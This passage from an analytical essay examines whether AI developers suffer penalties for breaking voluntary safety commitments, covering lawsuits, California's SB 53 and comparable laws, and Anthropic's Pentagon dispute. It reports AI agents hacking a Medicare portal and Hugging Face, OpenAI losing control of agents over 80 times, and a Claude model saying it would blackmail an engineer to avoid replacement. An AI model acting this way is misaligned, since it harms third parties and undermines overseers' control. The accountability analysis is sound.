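- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
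- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems.

A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's highest court accepted a loss of this kind in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, so the argument is not far-fetched. But private plaintiffs can't collect the civil penalties that the state can, and the main risk to the developers is a court order to stop.

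The claim about hacking is the strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal and AI agents have done it. But hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI denies having wanted its models to attack anyone. The claim about human-level AI is much weaker, because no statute forbids companies from developing it and a judge may think such a large decision belongs to legislators.

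The nonprofits base much of their case on the companies' warnings rather than their promises. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". A developer could face the same suit even if it had kept every safety commitment, though it would have given the plaintiffs less to quote if it had never discussed the risks. Another lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny mentions, accuses several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, so developers could face legal trouble both for continuing and for agreeing to slow down.

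### Australia's reaction to the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't find out until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

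The government was reacting to a break-in, and would have made the same complaint about a company that had promised nothing. The delay of about three months is closer to a lapse, since OpenAI had agreed in 2023 to share information about risks with governments. But that promise set no deadline and did not clearly cover reporting an attack to its victim. The immediate consequences were public criticism and the prospect of stricter rules, not a fine or a lost contract.

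The Trump administration dealt with the same problem in October, after Anthropic's models misused American government systems. Curi reported that the administration's new AI task force told the whole industry to notify the government of incidents immediately and fix their causes. Companies with no past incidents also had to prepare for the requirement.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The heaviest government measures against any developer came after Anthropic refused to drop limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The talks collapsed in February 2026.

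After Anthropic lost the contract, President Trump banned its products across the federal government. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the designation unprecedented.

The government argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that decides which operations its product will support. Lawmakers and courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and a company that adds its own limits is putting its judgement above theirs. A model that refuses an instruction halfway through an operation could also get soldiers killed. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives for the sake of ideology.

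Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argued that the Pentagon had gone far beyond choosing another supplier and was punishing the company for its opinions. OpenAI's Pentagon deal supports that argument. The deal reportedly had similar limits, so the Pentagon can't have found them completely unacceptable. The companies may have differed over who would interpret the limits.

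The courts ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, which she considered unlawful retaliation, and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", and rejected the retaliation claim.

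The rulings concern different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and its contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. If both rulings stand, contractors can use Claude for their other business. Anthropic was still considering an appeal to the full court.

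### Whether keeping a limit cost more than breaking a promise

Anthropic lost a contract and access to a major customer for keeping a limit, but it faced no government penalty for the weaker safety policy it adopted the same week. No government is known to have financially penalized any developer for withholding promised compute, publishing a model card late or rewriting a safety framework.

How much Anthropic lost is less certain. By the third quarter of 2026, the $200 million contract was worth little more than one day of the company's revenue. Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, but a company suing over a loss has reason to exaggerate it. Anthropic also gained consumers who admired its refusal. The rise in its mobile revenue between January and July would add more than $1 billion a year if it lasted,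 though some of it came from better models.

The Pentagon objected to the limit itself, and would have objected just as much if Anthropic had first mentioned it during the negotiations, so the comparison doesn't show that governments punish honesty. The June order against Fable 5 was not a punishment for a broken promise. Both measures show that the government actions that hurt a developer most can have little to do with whether it keeps its word.

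The Pentagon case does show that a developer's reputation for keeping its promises can become a liability when a large enough customer wants a promise dropped. Suppose customers who admire a limit are worth 30 to a developer, and a government customer worth 45 wants the limit removed. Keeping the limit then costs the developer a net 15, even though every customer knows about it and takes it into account when buying.

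The state lawsuits could still reverse the comparison. Texas is seeking $10,000 per violation, so a court would have to find 100,000 violations for the penalty to reach $1 billion, or about nine days of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Giving an outside expert a veto over new models could cost the company far more.

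## Voluntary promises turned into law as a delayed penalty

Developers that broke voluntary safety commitments paid no fines, but they now face laws that make some of those commitments compulsory. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar rules. On one reading, these laws are a delayed penalty, imposed by legislators after customers and investors mostly did not punish the broken promises. This reading is right only if the broken promises helped bring about the laws and the laws leave offenders worse off than if they had kept their word.

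### What California made compulsory

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Such a company must:

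- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the release, with a summary of its risk assessments (a system card can serve as the report);
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework.

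A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final votes, lists the cut among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying.

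SB 53 doesn't apply to anything that happened before 2026, but one can ask how it would treat the same conduct today.

| Earlier lapse | If it happened under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI withheld compute from its safety researchers | Probably legal, since the pledge was not part of a safety framework |
| Google published a model card 22 days late | Violation |
| OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 | Violation |
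| xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit on lying | Probably a violation, though xAI could argue that the limit didn't cover coding models |
| Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | Legal, if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days |

The entries for Google, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI depend on the models having been above the computing threshold, which outsiders often can't confirm. The committee also warned that some dangerous models could fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

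SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking a promise in its framework or publishing a report late, but lets the developer narrow or withdraw the promise if it does so openly.

### Whether the lapses led to the law

The timing is evidence against the idea that broken promises produced SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener introduced its predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024, when OpenAI's Superalignment team still existed and nobody had signed the Seoul commitments. SB 1047 was much stricter and would have required safety protocols before training, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. If a model caused serious harm, the developer could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. Newsom vetoed the bill because he objected that it covered only the most expensive models and did not account for how people used them. He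 then appointed a group of experts to recommend a better approach, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report.

California's proposals therefore became weaker as most of the lapses came to light. If anger over broken promises had been driving legislators, one would expect stronger proposals. Even the weaker bill might have failed without the lapses, but the Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0.

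Neither the committee's analysis nor Wiener's statement in it names a promise that a developer had broken. The committee worried mainly about what the models could do. It cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and an experiment in which a Claude model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The blackmail result came from Anthropic's own system card, so a developer that had kept its promise to publish test results gave legislators an argument for regulating it.

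Two passages in the analysis are more closely related to the lapses. The expert group had pointed out that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy and break no law, so employees who reported it might have no legal protection. SB 53 closed that gap. The committee also complained that model cards varied widely in detail, which could give the false impression that some models were safer than others. Google and Meta had both published very short cards a few months earlier, and legislators may have had them in mind. But the expert group was describing a hypothetical case, and the committee didn't mention either company.

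In a letter quoted by the committee, Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that, without it, competition could push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Five months later, Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause.

Legislators also had reasons to act that didn't depend on anyone's misconduct. The companies that signed the White House commitments had expected regulation to replace those commitments eventually. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that governments can write better policies later. A state could want that evidence even if every developer had kept every promise. According to Gallagher, the law took the form it did because getting anything passed required working with the industry's existing approach. On this account, the voluntary frameworks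 would have given legislators something to copy whether or not the companies had followed them.

The lapses could still plausibly have contributed, because they weakened the argument that the industry could police itself. But a small effect would have deterred nobody. Suppose the lapses raised the chance of a law from 60 to 70 percent, and the law costs each of five developers 100. The expected cost of the lapses to each developer is then 10. A developer that committed all of them and saved 30 would still be 20 ahead, because the offender bears only its own share of the cost, as with any damage to a collective reputation.

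### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

*Trust but Verify* credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls this the right starting point because detailed rules would soon be outdated. The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the European rules.

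| Law | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act and its general-purpose AI code | Assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

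New York also cut its maximum fine by 90% before the law was final. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed on the lower figures.

The European code is voluntary. A company that signs it promises to adopt and follow a safety framework, and can use this to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. European negotiators agreed on the Act's main terms in December 2023, before nearly all the lapses, so those later lapses can't have been the reason for the Act.

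Congress could still override the state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. Gallagher reports that the White House recommended this in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. President Trump had also ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive federal bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Congress overrode the state laws without comparable replacements, American developers could escape the delayed penalty before any of them had incurred it.

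### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that at that level the framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

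OpenAI answered that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had tested for that autonomy and not found it. The rule makes some sense on this reading, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage.

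The timing makes the defence less convincing. OpenAI explained what it had meant by the rule in the safety report for the model that was about to trigger it, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. It also admits having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relying on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode sponsored SB 53 and the Midas Project supported it, so both groups want the law enforced.

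A court might not accept ambiguity as an excuse. SB 53 protects a developer that makes a false statement in good faith if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, and it has no similar protection for a developer that fails to follow its framework. But a judge would first have to interpret the requirements of a framework that OpenAI wrote.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By December 2026 it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, though it may still be investigating in private.

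The California Attorney General sued OpenAI that November over the attack on Hugging Face, but did not cite SB 53 on the title page of the complaint. State officials had already decided that the attack was not serious enough for SB 53's reporting rule, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if somebody is killed or injured, or if the incident meets one of a few other narrow conditions. This is because another change made for the bill's opponents limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Wiener says Newsom made a mistake when he vetoed SB 1047 and signed the narrower law.

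### Promising less in the binding document

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no standard for what it must promise. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, on this arrangement: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher found it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. It defines levels of risk but doesn't bind the company to particular safeguards at each level. Anthropic's promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, so the company could drop it in February 2026 without changing the framework. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the framework because it is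 so easy to follow.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep the documents separate. The voluntary policy contains ambitions and matters of judgement, and the company revises it often. A lawyer would reasonably advise against making every ambition grounds for a lawsuit. But as a result, the binding document requires little of the company, which may abandon the detailed promises in the voluntary policy.

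Larger fines would make companies more careful to keep the promises in their frameworks, but would also give them a reason to include fewer. Suppose a promise earns a company goodwill worth 5, and the company has a one in ten chance of breaking it. If a breach would lose the company 20 in reputation, the expected loss is 2, and the promise is worth making. If the same promise goes into a binding document and a breach would also bring 60 in fines and legal trouble, the expected loss rises to 8, and the company leaves the promise out.

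A law could prevent this by setting minimum standards. Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed standards is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators. An independent board would partly address that concern because it could revise its standards faster than a legislature.

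The law partly covers the voluntary policy. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. The attorney general could sue Anthropic if it claimed to be following its Responsible Scaling Policy while knowing that it wasn't, but he couldn't stop the company from changing the policy.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its own legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to rating each new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, an earlier preview of it and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. It had published results under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category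 for loss of control.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied, and that the new document explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. The company may have rated the models without publishing the ratings. But SB 53 requires a summary of the results of the framework's risk assessments with each new model, so unpublished ratings might not be enough. This accusation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for the ratings in the system cards.

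### Eight minutes of sales

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute, so it earned $1 million roughly every eight minutes. The table shows how long it would take to earn the amount of several maximum fines, using both companies' revenue for that quarter.

| Maximum fine | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation ($1 million) | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
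| SB 53 before the cut ($10 million) | 1.3 hours | 2.2 hours |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation ($3 million) | 23 minutes | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act before the cut, repeat violation ($30 million) | 3.9 hours | 6.6 hours |
| EU AI Act (3 percent of annual revenue) | 11 days | 11 days |

If the Midas Project is right about the missing ratings, a court could count 12 violations, one for each of the four categories in each of the three releases. The maximum penalty would then be $12 million, which is less than three hours of OpenAI's sales.

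By Klein's reasoning, the fine only has to cover the part of the gain from breaking a promise that isn't offset by lost future profit. If a developer would gain $45 million by skipping promised tests and lose $30 million in future profit when customers found out, the fine would have to cover the remaining $15 million. A single fine of $1 million would leave the developer $14 million better off.

Supporters of the law can reply that the fine is the smallest part of what a developer stands to lose. A developer can also commit many violations. If a court counted each day that a required report was missing as a separate violation, a three-month delay could cost about $90 million. However, the penalty section doesn't say how to count violations, and no court has yet counted them this way.

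An investigation can also force a company to reveal information it would rather keep private. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the department had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, and was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. OpenAI then admitted to the department that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general cited that number in the November complaint and accused the company of withholding most of the details. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The investigation wasn't limited to SB 53, but one under SB 53 could expose a skipped test in the same way.

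Other people could use a proven violation too. Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic can sue if it misled them about its compliance, and a business customer's contract may let it leave a supplier that breaks the law. The attorney general could also cite the violation in an unfair-competition case and ask a judge to order changes, which might delay a model by months. Even one month's delay to an important model could easily cost the company more than the fine.

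These costs could be large enough to change a developer's behaviour, but no developer has yet incurred them for breaking SB 53. The best evidence that companies worry about them is that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for the law, which they would have had less reason to do if they expected to lose at most eight minutes of sales.

### Who bears the cost

SB 53 applies to a developer whether or not it has kept its promises. The legislature had no list of past offenders and gave nobody a lighter burden for good behaviour. Business groups that opposed parts of the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty.

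The law may still burden offenders more, because a company that already publishes good reports has less to change. Suppose complying costs 2 a year for that company and 10 for one that publishes almost nothing. The second company pays 8 more, which is roughly what it had been saving every year by publishing so little. It loses that saving from now on but keeps what it saved before. A penalty would also have to take back some of the earlier savings.

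A law of this kind can even help the large companies it regulates, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large developer as for a small one. A legal and reporting team that costs $5 million a year would take 1 percent of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million, but less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's. SB 53 limits this advantage by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties. The business groups objected to the exemption, arguing that a small company, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, could also build a dangerous model.

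Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. Its letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers were already doing and create "a level playing field". Shapiro's work on minimum standards predicts that companies in Anthropic's position lose from such laws, because a good reputation is worth less when the law makes everyone behave better. Anthropic apparently thought it would gain more than it lost if the law stopped rivals from saving money by publishing less. Its support is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law punished the whole industry, but is consistent with the law punishing Anthropic's less careful competitors.

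OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents.

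The request may have been sincere, since OpenAI had just seen what an unreleased model could do, but it also served the company's interests. OpenAI was already introducing closer monitoring, so the amendment would have made its rivals take on an expense it had already accepted. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes, and a rule for everyone would draw attention away from OpenAI's own failure. By September, California's Department of Justice was formally investigating the attack, and if OpenAI expected an investigation, it had good reason to show that it wanted stricter rules.

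The attorney general sued anyway, and his office argued in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. OpenAI's amendment would cover some of this third-party harm, but the company proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, under which a model would have to be able to get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A developer would have to watch for an agent that might steal a hospital's records, but not for one that might shut down the hospital's computers without reading anything.
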